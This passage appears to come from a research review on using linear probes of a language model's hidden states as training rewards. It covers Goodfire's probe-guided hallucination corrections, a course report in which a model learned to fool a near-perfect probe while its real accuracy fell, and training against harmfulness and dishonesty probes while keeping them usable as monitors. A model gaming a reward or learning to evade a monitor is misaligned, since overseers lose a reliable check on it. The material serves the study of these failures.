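Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 held-out prompts about biography, medicine, law and citations, with the probes running while the model wrote. Whenever the probes flagged a claim, the model wrote 32 responses. A program took the most common choice among maintaining, correcting and retracting the claim, picked the response with the highest probe score, and inserted it into the answer before the model continued.

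| System | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction, with credit for corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | None |
| Trained model without the probes | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original model with corrections inserted | 13.0 | 31% |
| Trained model with corrections inserted | 9.7 | 57% |
| Trained model with the best of 32 corrections inserted | 9.6 | 58% |

The counts in the middle column are averages over three runs and include false claims that the model corrects immediately afterwards. In the best system, the model successfully corrects or retracts about 3.1 of the 9.6 unsupported claims. It also wrongly challenges about 0.9 true claims per answer, which the researchers count as errors. That leaves 9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9 = 7.4 errors, 58% fewer than 17.5.

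So anyone who ran the trained model without the probes would get the 10% reduction. The probes and inserted corrections help a good deal even with the original model, partly because an early correction seems to make the model more careful in the rest of its answer. Training makes the corrections much better. Given one attempt at each false claim the probes caught, the original model fixed or retracted 17% of them, and the trained model 52%.

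Training also removed a useful behaviour, standing by true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. The original model did this 37% of the time, and the trained model almost never did, because maintaining a claim always earned zero reward. This matters because roughly one in eight of the claims flagged in the trained model's answers was true. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the answer. In one, the model was discussing a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, when it said it knew of no such case. It then repeatedly started to discuss the case and retracted what it had said.

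Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the test would miss any error that Gemini makes consistently. Prasad and colleagues audited some of the labels by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

### Cost and side effects

Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818 with the probes, against an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's shorter account of the work, gives a lower figure of roughly $2,500 for about 360 steps. These figures cover only the rewards, not the cost of having Gemini check millions of claims before the probes existed.

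An alternative is to ask the original model to grade corrections in words. Prasad and colleagues compared the two methods by using each to choose among 256 attempts by the untrained model. Choosing with the probes successfully handled 34% of the false claims caught, compared with 22% for the model's written scores. In an earlier version of the project, training on such written scores made the model hallucinate more.

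On ten standard benchmarks, most scores stayed within one point of the original model's. The largest change was a drop on MMLU from 69.2 to 67.2, a small loss but an undesirable one for a method meant to make a model more factual. The result on the mathematics benchmark MATH is hard to interpret because the original model scored 23.3 in this test but 83.8 in Google's own report, which suggests a problem with the testing procedure.

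The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce its errors by making fewer claims. When Gemini compared unmodified answers from the original and trained models, it chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time.

### Did the probes still work on the trained model?

Prasad and colleagues then ran the probes on the trained model instead of the frozen copy. The correction and retraction probes, which had supplied the reward, worked equally well on both. When the researchers used these probes to choose among 32 attempts, the model dealt successfully with about 55% of the false claims caught, whether the probes ran on the trained model or the copy.

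The other two probes selected the claims the model trained on but didn't supply the reward. On the trained model's unmodified answers, they found 61% of the hallucinations, and 88% of the claims they flagged were false. The published counts for the original model imply about 62% and 90%, so training barely reduced their performance.

The experiment can't support Goodfire's conclusion that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations, because with the frozen copy, changing the trained model's representations earned no reward. It does show that the model could have learned to write corrections that fooled the probes, but its success, as judged by Gemini, rose instead. Prasad and colleagues accept that this might change with further optimisation.

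The trained model also stayed close to the original. On the claims that the researchers compared, the average KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities was only 0.013 to 0.019 per token. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a preliminary run on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that others had trained with reinforcement learning alone. Their hidden states had barely moved, and a safety probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. The main study excluded these models because a model that has hardly changed can't show whether a probe survives change. The Goodfire result is more informative because the model's behaviour clearly changed, but the small divergence still makes it a mild test.

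### Where a probe reward fails

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also had success with a frozen model. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they attached a probe to a frozen model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it to predict whether an answer meets each item in a marking scheme. Training another model with the probe's scores as its reward raised that model's marks on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. When an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts was the judge instead, the marks reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. They wanted to make judging more efficient and did not set out to test whether the probe could still monitor a model. Their results show that the frozen model doesn't have to be a copy of the one in training.

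A student project at Stanford had a much worse result. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) studied a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer exactly. A linear probe they trained on the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning separated correct solutions from incorrect ones with an AUC of 98%.

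They then made the probe's score the only reward for 100 steps, in two runs. One started from a model already trained on the game with reinforcement learning, and the other from a model that hadn't been.

| Starting model | Probe's average score | Checking program's average score |
|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.32 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.47 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.17 |

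By the end of training, the probe classified nearly all of the model's solutions as correct, but most of them were wrong. The model had learned to imitate the style of correct solutions without getting the arithmetic right.

No gradient passed through the probe in any of these runs, although Yeung and Ramaswamy blame the collapse on giving the model "gradient access" to it. The probe read a reference copy of the model, which the researchers reloaded from the latest checkpoint in each round. This setup falls between reading the model in training and reading a permanently frozen copy. Freezing the copy for the whole run might not have prevented the collapse, because the texts themselves caused errors in the probe's readings.

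They also claim that training caused the probe's direction to influence the model's answers, which it had not done before. The evidence is weak. At best, pushing the hidden states along that direction gave an accuracy 8 percentage points higher than pushing them in a random direction, a difference of about eight answers out of 97.

Limiting the probe's role prevented the collapse but brought little benefit. In one version, the reward was the checking program's score multiplied by the probe's, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. In another, the probe only chose which four of eight attempts the model would learn from. These versions raised accuracy on the model's first answer by 2.8 and 1.5 percentage points over ordinary training, but neither gain was significant in the more cautious analysis. The same probe was much more useful after training, when choosing the best of 16 attempts with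 it raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also propose using the probe as a baseline, a number that the training program subtracts from each reward to reduce noise. The baseline for one attempt would be the average probe score of the other attempts at the same problem. It doesn't depend on the tokens in the attempt it adjusts, so its expected effect is zero for the same reason that the reward for "Austin" and "Houston" cancelled out. They wrote the code but did not run the comparison. They expect the baseline to produce the same final model as ordinary training, so any gain would be in stability or speed.

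This is a course report on one small model, one game and one training algorithm, so it can't establish a general rule about probes. But accuracy fell sharply and the checking program was exact, so the report is good evidence that a very accurate probe can fail as a reward.

The study differs from Goodfire's in too many ways to tell which one explains the different results. Goodfire's model was 24 times as large. Its reward included several checks besides the probes, and the probes were trained on over 600,000 graded corrections and retractions, many of them failures. Goodfire also used a learning rate a tenth as high and a penalty 20 times as strong for moving away from the original model.

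### Backpropagating through the probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines backpropagating through the probe, which puts the most direct pressure on hidden states. The researchers trained three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters this way, using probes for harmfulness or dishonesty. The models trained against harmfulness either had never learned to refuse or had had that ability removed.

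When the probes stayed fixed, the probe scores improved but the models' behaviour changed little. When the researchers kept updating the probes as the models changed, harmful answers became much less common and honesty improved. The models still seldom refused harmful requests and tended to reinterpret them instead. For example, one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. The versions selected for further testing kept at least 95% of their performance on general benchmarks.

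Nanda had worried that repeatedly retraining a probe might produce a model that no probe could read. In these experiments, a newly trained linear probe still detected the property about as well as one trained on the original model. This is the best evidence so far against a blanket rule that probes must never be used in training. However, a new probe of the same kind is a weaker safeguard than a separate tool reserved for testing. Training a new probe also requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which developers won't have for a problem they haven't yet noticed.
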